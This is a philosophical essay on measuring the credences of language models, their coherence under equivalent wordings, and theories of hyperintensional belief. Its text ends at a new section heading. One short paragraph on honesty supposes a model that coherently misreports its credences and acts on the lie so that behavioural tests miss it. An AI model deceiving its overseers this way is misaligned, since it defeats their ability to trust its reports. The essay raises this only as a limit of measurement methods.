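# Coherence norms for the elicited beliefs of language models

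## How a belief is elicited from a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People ask these programs for facts, forecasts and diagnoses, and often want to know how sure the model is of its answer. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and infers from the response that the model believes he did to degree 0.70. The researcher then asks "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and gets 0.55. The pair of questions comes from Keeling and Street (2024), *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, who point out that models do respond differently to questions that mean the same thing. This raises the question of whether the difference between 0.70 and 0.55 shows that something has gone wrong.

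Philosophers call a degree of belief in a claim a credence, and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Nobody can observe a model's credence directly. What the researcher has is an elicited credence, the number that some stated procedure assigns to the model for a claim in a given wording. The gap of 0.15 might therefore lie in the model, or the procedure might be a poor instrument. It might also be harmless, if the two questions differ in a way that entitles a believer to treat them differently. A coherence norm is a requirement on how beliefs fit together, whether or not they are true. The one at stake here is the invariance norm, under which equivalent formulations receive the same credence. (Whether norms of this kind bind a language model at all is itself in dispute.)

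A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of stages called layers, which mix in information from earlier tokens. The numbers inside the layers are the model's activations. The last layer outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "banana". To produce text, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly.

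All of those probabilities are for tokens, whereas a credence is attached to a proposition, the claim that a sentence expresses. Most people would say that "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" express the same proposition. A model receives only sentences, so anyone who wants to attribute a credence to it needs a way to connect strings of words to claims about the world. Researchers use four methods to do this.

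### Four ways to take a reading

The most direct bridge runs through the word "yes". Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from the probability that "yes" follows the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim. That number comes out too low, because a model can also agree with "yeah" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and call the sum as(p), the assent probability. It is still too low, since some probability goes to replies that duck the question, such as a refusal to discuss the subject. So they compute the same sum for all the ways of disagreeing, ds(p), the dissent probability, and define the credence as assent's share of the two:

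cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model puts probability 0.56 on assent, 0.24 on dissent and 0.20 on everything else, its credence in p is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. A shortcut is to count only "yes" as assent and only "no" as dissent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same ratio with the tokens "True" and "False" to measure a model's confidence in an answer it has just produced.

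Finding the credence in not-p requires a separate question, and the definition does not force the credences in p and not-p to sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues leave this open on purpose. They regard the sum as something a rational believer ought to get right, and if the definition guaranteed it, measuring a model's credences could never show that the model had got it wrong.

They also exclude replies like "I am quite sure that p", because they want to check a model's expressions of confidence against its credence, and that check is worthless if the expressions help determine the credence. Keeling and Street think such exclusions are arbitrary, because "probably" conveys an attitude to the claim just as "yes" does, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. This objection is much weaker if the prompt permits only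 "yes" or "no", although that instruction also changes the text the model responds to. Their other objection is harder to answer. Any ratio of this kind depends on one phrasing of the question and privileges it over others that mean the same.

Using the ratio as a credence assumes that a model more inclined to say yes believes more strongly. Hofweber and colleagues accept that this covers only what they call revealed belief, and that it fails for a model that has learned to lie. Calculating the ratio also requires the token probabilities, which most deployed models do not expose. An outsider can estimate them by asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers, but the count depends on settings that the user picks, mainly temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each token is sampled. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, halving the temperature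 squares the odds, so a credence of 0.70 (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 0.84. Doubling the temperature instead gives 0.60. Keeling and Street recommend a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no unlikely tokens cut off. Even then, they see no established reason why the frequencies should reflect a belief.

One can also ask the model to state a probability. A typical prompt, from *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, is "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." This method works on any chatbot. It assumes that the stated probability reflects something that was already in the model before the request and that also affects its other behavior.

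*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model reads its stated confidence off its own token probabilities, using trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the line break right after the answer explained 38%, and when the researchers transplanted those activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. So the stated number reflects an internal state that forms before anyone asks for a number. The experiment used the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, not of a later "yes", so it does not directly compare the stated number with the assent ratio. But it removes the main reason to expect the two to agree, which was that the model reads the number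 off its token probabilities. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found a similar mismatch between the probabilities a model stated for its own choices and those implied by the choices it made.

Choices and bets are the traditional way to elicit beliefs from people. If someone can choose between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q, their choice reveals which they think is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a model cannot receive the dollar and might not care about it if it could. A researcher can still describe stakes in the prompt and watch what the model does. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave one point for a right answer, took away λ points for a wrong one and gave zero for abstaining. If a model has credence c in its answer, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)λ, which is at least zero when c is at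 least λ / (1 + λ). A penalty of 1.5 puts that threshold at 0.6. The model should then answer if c is 0.70 and abstain if c is 0.55, so a change of wording that moved c from one to the other could change the decision.

Elicitation by choice assumes that the model understands the stakes and acts on them, but either assumption can fail. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o offered 1:1 more than half the time when asked for fair betting odds on its own answers, apparently because it misunderstood the request. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never abstained, even at a penalty of 100, where answering makes sense only above a credence of 0.99. Taken at face value, their choices imply near-certainty, but their average stated confidence on a set of very hard questions ranged from about 0.51 to 0.94 across models.

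In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a weaker assumption, which does not require knowing the model's preferences. They take patients to whom a model assigns the same probability of, say, heart disease, and check whether its decisions about those patients still predict who is ill. If the decisions do, they draw on information that the stated probability leaves out. Every model tested showed this effect to some degree, though it was small in the strongest ones.

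The last instrument, a belief probe, is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, rather than its answers, to output whether the model treats a statement as true as it processes it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. Researchers usually train the probe on statements whose truth they already know. They need access to the model's internals, and they must assume that something in them plays the role of belief and that the probe detects it rather than a correlated property of the statement, such as being widely believed.

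Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity that every prompt measures with some noise. They gave each model 16 prompts about the same case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, asking for probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred the single number that best accounted for the responses. For the best models, one plain request for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all 16 prompts, but for weak models it did much worse. This is decent support for using a stated probability to measure belief, at least for capable models facing yes-or-no unknowns.

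### The probability axioms

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability theory and epistemology* (1998), the degrees of belief of an ideally rational person satisfy the axioms of probability. For credences in sentences there are three:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. A logical truth gets credence 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then cr(A or B) = cr(A) + cr(B).

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) show a model breaking the third norm. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would fall in one range and 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjacent range. It gave 0.8167 for the two ranges combined, but the separate probabilities add up to 0.7833.

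A claim A and its negation cannot both be true, so by the third axiom cr(A or not-A) = cr(A) + cr(not-A). "A or not-A" is a logical truth, so its credence is 1, and cr(A) and cr(not-A) therefore sum to 1.

Now suppose A and B are equivalent, so that neither can be true without the other. Then exactly one of A and not-B is true, and by the same reasoning cr(A) + cr(not-B) = 1. Since cr(B) + cr(not-B) = 1 as well, cr(A) = cr(B). In the Fincher case, a credence of 0.55 in the second wording means 0.45 in its negation. Adding the 0.70 for the first wording gives 1.15 for the disjunction of the first wording and the negation of the second, which should have a credence of exactly 1.

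The proof is short and depends almost entirely on what "cannot" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with two claims, each true or false, which make four combinations. A logical connection between the claims rules out some of them. If A and B are equivalent, only two remain: both true and both false. Which sentences count as equivalent therefore depends on which combinations one rules out in advance. Few sentences are equivalent if one rules out only what the words "and", "or" and "not" exclude. Many more are, including all the theorems of mathematics, if one rules out whatever is false in every possible world (every complete way things could have been).

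### Six grades of equivalence

It helps to sort equivalences by what makes them hold.

| Grade | Two formulations | What makes them equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "The shop shuts at six. True or false?" / the same sentence with the options "(A) True, (B) False" | The sentence is the same |
| Paraphrase or translation | "The shop shuts at six." / "The shop closes at six." | The meaning is the same |
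| Co-referring names | "Mark Twain was born in Missouri." / "Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri." | Twain was Clemens |
| Simple logic | "The lamp and the heater are not both on." / "The lamp is off or the heater is off." | One short inference |
| Remote logic or mathematics | "The hall has 1,147 seats." / "The number of seats in the hall is 31 times 37." | A calculation or proof, possibly a very long one |
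| Payoff | "Take an umbrella if the chance of rain is above one third." / "Getting wet is twice as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Decide whether to take one." | The same choice is best at every credence |

Payoff differs from the others because it relates decisions, not claims. Smolin and Wilder use three versions, telling the model that it should act if the probability is above one third, that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. In general, a gain of r against a loss of 1 makes acting worthwhile above a credence of 1 / (r + 1). The payoffs match this threshold only for someone who wants the best average result. A model that bets only at a higher credence, as the weaker ones often did, might be averse to risk, and Smolin and Wilder decline to call that irrational.

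Calling two formulations "equivalent" is imprecise without specifying the kind of equivalence. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a belief should survive rephrasing, and give the example of "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". These are not paraphrases, because "smaller than or equal to" is a weaker relation. If the two numbers were replaced with equal ones, the second sentence would be true and the first false. The original sentences are still equivalent in the sense that both are truths of arithmetic and hold in every possible world. But in that sense each is also equivalent to any other theorem, including theorems whose proofs nobody has found. A norm that covers the pair because the sentences are nearly paraphrases is therefore much weaker than one that covers it because both are necessary truths.

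Some inconsistencies are also easier to excuse than others. A person who is confident about Twain's birthplace but unsure about Clemens's may understand both sentences and reason without error, but not know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens's pen name. Someone may likewise be unsure of the product of 31 and 37 because they haven't calculated it. It is hard to think of a comparable excuse for changing one's mind when the answer options are labeled with letters.

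The Fincher questions belong with the paraphrases, though someone still has to decide that they count as paraphrases. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) requires a model to give a claim the same credence across question formats, languages, paraphrases and irrelevant additions to the prompt, and calls this the "law of one price", a term from finance. The law applies only across variations that the model's deployer has declared to preserve meaning. This restriction matters because style in a model's training text can be evidence about who is writing, and therefore about what they are likely to assert.

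### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Coherence is different from accuracy, which is closeness to the truth. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by precisely 150%. These beliefs are perfectly coherent but hopeless as forecasts. Incoherent beliefs can also be more accurate than coherent ones. A model that gives 0.98 to "Paris is in France" and 0.05 to "Paris is not in France" is incoherent, since its credences sum to 1.03 rather than 1. A model that gives 0.5 to each is coherent. But by the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), the incoherent model has an error of 0.0029 and the coherent model has an error of 0.5.

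A model is calibrated if 80% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other credence. A calibrated model can still give the same claim different credences in different wordings. For example, if five of ten claims are true, a model could give 0.5 to all ten in one wording, then give 1 to the true claims and 0 to the false ones in another. It would be perfectly calibrated in both wordings, even though its credence in every claim changed. Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in calibration. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), five models answered between 64% and 69% of prediction-market questions correctly, but the average gap between their confidence and their success rate ranged from 12 to nearly 40 percentage points.

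A speaker is honest when their reports match their beliefs. Keeling and Street note that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. A model whose real credence in a claim is 0.9 could also report 0.1 for the claim and 0.9 for its negation, in every wording and every language, without violating any axiom. If the model also acted in line with the false report, tests of behaviour would miss the lie too. Yamin and colleagues concede that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass their tests.

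## Hyperintensional accounts of belief

Someone who is sure that Mark Twain was born in Missouri, but unsure whether Samuel Clemens was, seems to have two credences in one claim. The standard model rules this out because it identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a credence function gives each set a single number. Since Twain was Clemens, the claims about Twain and Clemens are the same set, and so the same proposition. Philosophers who want to allow both credences have to revise the model's account of either what people believe or how people are related to what they believe.

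### Extensional, intensional and hyperintensional

Philosophers classify contexts by which expressions can be swapped in them without changing whether the whole sentence is true. In an extensional context, two names or descriptions of the same thing are interchangeable, and so are two sentences that are both true or both false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*, Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. In an intensional context such swaps can fail, but expressions that match in every possible world are still interchangeable. The word "necessarily" creates an intensional context. Venus is necessarily Venus, but not necessarily the brightest planet in the evening sky, since another planet might have been brighter. In a hyperintensional context, even swapping expressions that match in every possible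 world can change whether the sentence is true.

Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for Venus as it appears in the evening and in the morning. Most philosophers now think that a name refers to the same thing in every possible world, which makes "Hesperus is Phosphorus" a necessary truth. Swapping the names after "necessarily" therefore doesn't change whether a sentence is true. Swapping them after "Ana believes that" seems to be able to, because Ana may expect to see Hesperus tonight and not Phosphorus. Similarly, "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's last theorem are both true in every possible world, yet plenty of children believe the first and have no opinion on the second. If these belief reports are accurate, belief is hyperintensional, meaning that a person can believe one of two necessarily equivalent claims without believing the other.

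A crossword example from Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, fits the definitions less neatly. Two people are trying to complete an English word that has four blanks followed by MT. Both know the word "dreamt", can spell it and would use it correctly in an essay, but only one of them thinks of it. The example involves a single contingent claim, that English has a word spelled d-r-e-a-m-t, rather than two equivalent sentences. The stuck solver can use that claim to write an essay but not to complete the crossword. So there are two phenomena to explain, and a theory that distinguishes beliefs about Hesperus from beliefs about Phosphorus may not help explain the crossword case.

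The claims so far are descriptive. Elga and Rayo make the further, normative claim that people may rationally believe equivalent things to different degrees. They argue for it with a story in which Dr. Watson must solve a logic problem by noon or Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb. Experts take hours over such problems. With seconds left, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is obviously reasonable. Yet on the standard theory, Watson already gives the right answer a credence of 1, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing. By the standards that people apply to each other, Watson is not irrational to be uncertain about a logical truth, though one can still insist that an ideal reasoner would have known the answer.

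### Ignorance about words

Robert Stalnaker kept the standard model and tried to explain why people merely seem not to believe some necessary truths. On his view, as described in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023), to believe that P is to be in a state that one would be in, under optimal conditions, only if P and because of P. A state that tracks P in this way also tracks whatever is true in exactly the same worlds. It follows that everyone believes every necessary truth, including Fermat's last theorem. The hesitant student doesn't know a contingent fact about language, that this string of symbols expresses a necessary truth.

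Sometimes this is clearly the right diagnosis. In *Logical omniscience*, a blog post of July 2026, Schwarz describes someone who walks around in a T-shirt and says "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit", but is quite sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature. This person is unsure about the Fahrenheit scale, not the weather. One can treat Twain and Clemens similarly, by saying that the believer has one opinion about the man and doesn't know that he had a second name.

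Stalnaker saw that proofs are harder to account for by reinterpreting mathematical knowledge as knowledge about words. Suppose a student knows that the axiom sentences of some system are true and that its one rule of inference leads from true sentences to true sentences. Then every theorem sentence is true in every world compatible with what the student knows, so the student knows of each theorem sentence that it is true. The reinterpretation therefore still makes the student omniscient, though about words instead of numbers.

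Bjerring and Tang also report an objection from Hartry Field. One amateur believes that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with a compass and straightedge, and another believes that a certain map needs more than four colors. Neither belief could be true, so the standard model gives them the same content, the empty set of worlds. Yet the two amateurs act differently, since the first picks up a compass and the second picks up colored pencils. Field doubts that different attitudes to sentences could explain this, and it does seem more natural to say that one belief is about angles and the other about maps.

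### Fragments and access tables

Stalnaker answered the problem about proofs with fragmentation, the view that one mind holds several bodies of information, each coherent and each available under different conditions. David Lewis gave an example from his own beliefs. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The three beliefs are jointly impossible, but he never used all three at once. If a student has the axioms in one fragment and the rule in another, the theorems need not be in either.

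Elga and Rayo turn this into a theory of decision. They represent a state of mind by an access table, which pairs each condition in which a person might have to choose with a coherent credence function. For the stuck crossword solver, with numbers added for illustration, part of the table might look like this:

| Condition | Credence that English has a word spelled "dreamt" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
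| Writing an essay about sleep | 0.99 | Use the word |
| Doing the crossword, with "dreamt" in mind | 0.99 | Write DREA |
| Doing the crossword, without "dreamt" in mind | 0.05 | Leave the blanks |

In each condition, the solver should make the choice with the highest expected value given the credences in that row. If a correct entry gains a point, a wrong one loses a point and a blank scores zero, writing DREA has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the second row and 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 in the third, so the solver acts sensibly in both.

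Elga and Rayo attribute to the solver whichever beliefs would best predict what the solver does across the whole table. High credence in a single row isn't enough for belief, because the solver would then believe both that "dreamt" is a word and that it isn't. Requiring high credence in every row is too strict, because the solver does believe that it is a word. On this account, an elicited credence measures one row of the table.

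The view works best for memory. In an earlier paper, *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Elga and Rayo compare a phone book with a reverse phone book, which lists the same entries by number. The two contain the same information, but only the second helps someone who has a number and wants a name. Elga and Rayo also describe Jack, who can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H but cannot come up with a name when asked who lives there. It would be misleading to say simply that Jack believes Ogden lives in 23-H, and just as misleading to say that he doesn't, because one has to add what he can use the information for.

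Deciding how finely to divide the conditions in an access table is difficult. If every wording of a question gets its own row, the table can fit any pattern of answers but explains none of them. Elga and Rayo want rows fine enough to capture what the person is disposed to do and coarse enough to describe it systematically. This advice is sensible but leaves a lot to judgment, so a critic and a defender of the same inconsistent believer could draw up different tables.

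Bjerring and Tang's own objection is to what they call local omniscience. Suppose that in one fragment a person knows some premises and all the rules needed to derive a conclusion from them. The fragment is a set of possible worlds, and the premises and rules hold in all of them. The result of each step of the derivation therefore holds in all of them too, so the person knows the conclusion in that fragment however long the derivation is. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to yield sentences that nobody could recognize as consequences.

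One could avoid this problem by allowing that a person may fail to combine even two premises and a rule. But then someone might know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, without concluding that Rome has many fountains. A theory that allows this no longer describes competent people. One could also say that the person knows the rule in general but fails to recognize an instance of it. Bjerring and Tang reply that people miss instances when they don't grasp the form of a sentence, and this person understands all the sentences involved.

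Elga and Rayo's table technically avoids the objection. Its worlds include some where words like "and" don't have their usual meaning, and each row need only rule out unusual meanings for the sentences that the person is attending to there. They describe Gottlob Frege this way, as he was just before Bertrand Russell's letter of 1902. Every obvious consequence of Frege's system was accessible somewhere in his table, but the one that exposed the contradiction was accessible only when he had that instance in mind, which he didn't until Russell wrote. This account requires dividing attention very finely. In their toy model, someone can attend to "it is windy and raining" without attending to "it is raining", and they admit that this may not be realistic. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the version of fragmentation that Lewis's example suggests, which has a few large, stable compartments.

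### Beliefs as answers to questions

Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek hold that people believe a proposition only as an answer to some question. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, explain the idea with Chip, whose debit card has the security code 107. Chip may believe that the code is 107 as an answer to "What's the code?" and have no belief about whether it is prime, because that is a different question. A question divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. A mind has good reason to tie its beliefs to questions because, as Murillo Vargas (2025) points out in *SSPP 2025*, someone who wants to know whether it is raining only has to deal with two cells and can ignore every other difference between worlds.

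However, "the code is prime" is also a partial answer to "What's the code?", since it groups together the cells for 101, 103, 107 and the other primes. On these accounts, anyone who believes an answer to a question also believes everything that answer entails about the same question, so Chip must believe that the code is prime after all. Similarly, "Is the code one of 101, 103, 107 ...?", with all the three-digit primes listed, divides the worlds in exactly the same way as "Is the code a three-digit prime?", so someone who believes "yes" to one must believe "yes" to the other. This matters for the invariance norm because relativity to questions can explain why a person recalls a fact in reply to one question and not another, but it cannot explain different credences in answer to equivalent yes-or-no questions.

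Kipper and colleagues also think the account misidentifies what limits belief. Yalcin attributes those limits to the resources needed to represent a fine division of possibilities. Whether a chess position contains a forced checkmate is a yes-or-no matter that takes one bit to represent, while the position itself takes about 133. Yet players can see the position at a glance and may have no idea about the checkmate, even if they know a method that would eventually settle it, because they lack the time to carry it out. *Idle Questions* (2024), by the same three philosophers, adds that Hoek's version makes the link between belief and action too rigid.

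Their alternative drops the closure rules. To believe something is to be disposed to run an algorithm that leads one to act on it soon enough in the circumstances that are normal for that belief. Chip may have a quick method for checking a number against a list but none for testing whether it is prime. He may also recognize his code among multiple-choice options but fail to recall it for a blank space, or forget it when loud music is playing. The account handles every example so far, but it predicts very little until the normal circumstances for each belief are specified.

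### Names, guises and opaque credence

All the accounts so far keep propositions coarse and complicate the account of the believer. Another approach is to make propositions finer by using structured propositions, which have parts much as sentences do. If the parts are the things and properties that the belief is about, Fermat's last theorem and "1 + 1 = 2" are different propositions, because they have different parts. The Twain and Clemens sentences still express the same proposition, since both names refer to the same man. Referentialists accept this result because they hold that the things and properties a belief is about determine what the belief is.

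Chalmers argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* that referentialism is false of credence. An earlier version of that paper, *Probability and Propositions*, gives a simple case. Utterson knows that Dr. Jekyll has a certain property P. One in ten people with P have schizophrenia, but nine in ten people with both P and a second property, Q, have it. Utterson then sees that Mr. Hyde has Q. Hyde is Jekyll, but Utterson does not suspect this. If "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" are the same proposition, Utterson has just learned that Jekyll has Q. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia should then rise from 0.1 to 0.9, which is plainly wrong.

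The same rule works well in a second case, once the names are treated as distinct. In the 1980s someone calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote letters to newspapers in northern California. Suppose the scholar Don Foster gives a credence of 0.5 to each of two suspects, the novelist Thomas Pynchon and an obscure poet, Tom Hawkins. Foster then finds similarities of style that have a probability of 0.99 if Hawkins wrote the letters and 0.01 if Pynchon did. His credence in "Tinasky is Hawkins" should rise to 0.99. But if Tinasky was Hawkins, a referentialist has to say that this proposition is the same as "Tinasky is Tinasky", which had a credence of 1 from the start, so the evidence could not have raised it.

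The cases of Foster and Utterson support a stronger normative conclusion than Watson's. Watson is uncertain because he cannot reason fast enough, but Foster and Utterson make no mistake and need no extra time, and a perfect reasoner with their evidence would have the same credences. Rationality also cannot require people to know all true identities. Suppose "Fred" names the truth value of the claim that it will rain tomorrow. If it will rain, "Fred is True" is a necessary identity, so anyone who had to be certain of every true identity would have to know tomorrow's weather and, by the same argument, every other truth.

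Referentialists usually reply that people believe a proposition under a guise, a way of thinking of the thing it is about. Foster always believed the proposition under its "Tinasky is Tinasky" guise and only later came to believe it under the other guise. Chalmers objects that this requires a separate credence function for each guise, with no rule for how evidence that arrives under one guise should affect credence under another. If one instead attaches credence to pairs of a guise and a proposition, the usual rules apply again, but the objects of credence are no longer referential. Elga and Rayo see guises as access tables in another notation, one that attaches the condition to what someone believes rather than to the believing. A referentialist can still say that these are old puzzles about belief with numbers added, and that the old answers still apply.

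Chalmers's own proposal uses scenarios, which are detailed hypotheses about what the world is like and one's place in it. Given a full description of a scenario in which the letters trace back to Pynchon, Foster would deny that Tinasky was Hawkins. "Tinasky is Hawkins" therefore holds in only some scenarios, while "Tinasky is Tinasky" holds in all. The proposal works well for names but does not help with theorems, because a sentence holds in a scenario if an idealized reasoner would accept it given the full description, and such a reasoner would accept every theorem in every scenario.

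Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, calls claims about credence opaque. Tom may have a high credence that George Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Eric Blair is, although Blair was Orwell's real name. Objective chance, in Mahtani's terms, is intensional but not hyperintensional, so the chance that Orwell wins a lottery is the same as the chance that Blair does. The hyperintensionality of credence therefore comes from the believer rather than from probability as such. Mahtani considers several ways to rebuild the theory of credence to account for opacity, including those of Stalnaker and Chalmers, and finds difficulties in all of them.

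If guises are anything like words in the head, they may also be too fine-grained. Jago (2024), in *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics*, imagines Anna describing her bad eyesight to Cath, whom she thinks of as the eye doctor. Anna has never heard the word "ophthalmologist", but it still seems right to say that she believes Cath is an ophthalmologist. So someone who lacks a word but has a paraphrase for it can still hold the belief that the word would express.

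### Impossible worlds and topics

Jaakko Hintikka added impossible worlds to the possible ones to distinguish one theorem from another. These are ways things could not have been but which a believer has not ruled out. Suppose someone is certain that a hall has 1,147 seats but puts 30% of their credence on worlds where 1,147 isn't 31 times 37. Their credence that the number of seats is 31 times 37 is then 70%. Jago explains that the theorist can keep using ordinary logic, because validity depends only on the possible worlds, and the impossible ones are used only to represent what people believe.

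Unrestricted impossible worlds, however, allow any combination of beliefs. A believer could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Excluding only the worlds with obvious contradictions could bring omniscience back, because a long proof is a chain of obvious steps. Jago compares this with the paradox of the heap, where no particular grain makes the difference between a heap and a few grains. Anyone who falls short of omniscience fails to take some trivial step, but in Jago's view it is never determinate which one. This is a plausible description of people, but it is little help in deciding whether a given pair of answers is inconsistent enough to count as a fault.

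Acting on such credences raises another problem. Elga and Rayo imagine a pianist who must press a key with one finger of the left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same action, but if an agent can have different credences in equivalent sentences, the two descriptions can have different expected values. The theory then needs a principled way to choose between the descriptions, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

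Other philosophers use subject matter to limit what a person counts as believing. In 1700 William III believed that England could avoid war with France. This entails that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but it would be odd to credit William with a belief about nuclear war. Jago develops this idea for all-or-nothing belief using truthmakers, which are states of affairs wholly relevant to the truth of a sentence. On this account, a proposition is a set of such states. A person believes a proposition if it is part of their total belief state, meaning that each of the proposition's states is part of some state in the total, and each state in the total contains one of the proposition's states. Someone who believes "A and B" therefore also believes A, but someone who believes A need not believe "A or C", since C may concern something they have no beliefs about.

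On this account, one may believe "The lamp is on" without believing "The lamp is on, and the lamp or the heater is on", although the two are logically equivalent, because the second adds the heater as a topic. However, reordering, regrouping and double negation do not change what one believes, and neither does replacing "The lamp and the heater are not both on" with "The lamp is off or the heater is off". Simple inferences therefore do not all have the same status, since some add a topic and others only rearrange what is already there.

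Francesco Berto and Aybüke Özgün use topics to describe framing effects, as when people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. They combine topic with a distinction between beliefs active in working memory and beliefs left in long-term memory. Their account seems right as a description, but it gives no reason to think better of an operation when it is described in terms of survival.

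Chess is again the hard case, as Jago admits. A player can make a bad move without lacking any concept or keeping their beliefs in separate compartments, and the better move was on topic. Jago says he can follow only so many lines of the form "if I move here, you'll move there" before his mind gives up.

### Access rather than ignorance

Schwarz takes cases like this to show something most of the literature has missed, that a person can have all the information needed for a conclusion and not have put it together. His example from arithmetic is the rule that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. He explained it to his ten-year-old daughter for a two-digit number with digits a and b. The number is 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. She could not have said of any step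 that she hadn't known it, even if each step is treated as a fact about notation.

If so, impossible worlds describe the wrong kind of failure. Schwarz asks which world a player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves gave credence to. It can't be a world where the opponent's bishop is unable to reach the crucial square, because the player knew that it could. The other candidates are no better. The player had the relevant information but failed to access it.

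Fragmentation is closer to the truth, but Schwarz calls it a crude simplification. People can typically combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but fail when they need to combine seven or eight. The models he knows of don't predict this. He suggests thinking of a large database that stores information in many formats. A search can fail because the entry is badly indexed, or because it is too hard to convert into the format the task requires.

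Elga and Rayo offer a partial answer. In their model, a person can work through a problem by attending to one part after another, and each step adds a little logical information to the access table. That would let Schwarz's player find the checkmate eventually. But the table only records how much someone can put together at once, and Elga and Rayo deliberately take no position on the mental processes responsible. The algorithms of Kipper and colleagues come closer to what Schwarz wants, because their theory includes time and method. Schwarz offers no model himself, and he is not sure that there is a simple one that abstracts from the details of a particular mind.

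His distinction helps sort the cases. Utterson lacks information, and his two credences are two beliefs. The chess player has the information but cannot use it in time, which is a limit. Neither description fits someone who changes their answer because a question has lettered options. Fragmentation can describe that person too, by giving the lettered version its own row, but that doesn't make the change reasonable. Payoff equivalence comes up only for accounts that tie belief to conditions of choice.

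| Account | Grades at which credence may differ | What a difference amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of worlds, with ignorance about words (Stalnaker) | None for the proposition itself; answers may differ from paraphrase up to remote mathematics if the speaker doesn't know what the words express | A limit on knowledge of language |
| Fragmentation (Elga and Rayo) | Any, including format and payoff, if the new wording puts the believer in a different row | A limit; a fault if it breaks an obvious entailment between sentences the believer is attending to |
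| Answers to questions (Yalcin, Hoek) | None between equivalent questions; the same claim may fare differently as an answer to a different question | A limit on how finely the believer divides the possibilities |
| Circumstances and algorithms (Kipper and colleagues) | Any, if the believer's methods work for one wording and not the other | A limit of time, memory or method |
| Structured propositions | Simple logic and remote mathematics; also names, if the parts are ways of thinking of things | Two beliefs |
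| Scenarios and opaque credence (Chalmers, Mahtani) | Co-referring names; for Chalmers, not logic or mathematics | Two beliefs, which a perfect reasoner could share |
| Impossible worlds (Hintikka, Jago) | Simple logic and remote mathematics; also names, if some worlds separate them | Two beliefs; a fault if the missing step is trivial, a limit if the proof is long |
| Topics and truthmakers (Jago) | Simple logic, if one sentence adds a topic; remote mathematics | Two beliefs with different subject matters |

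## The case for giving equivalent questions the same credence

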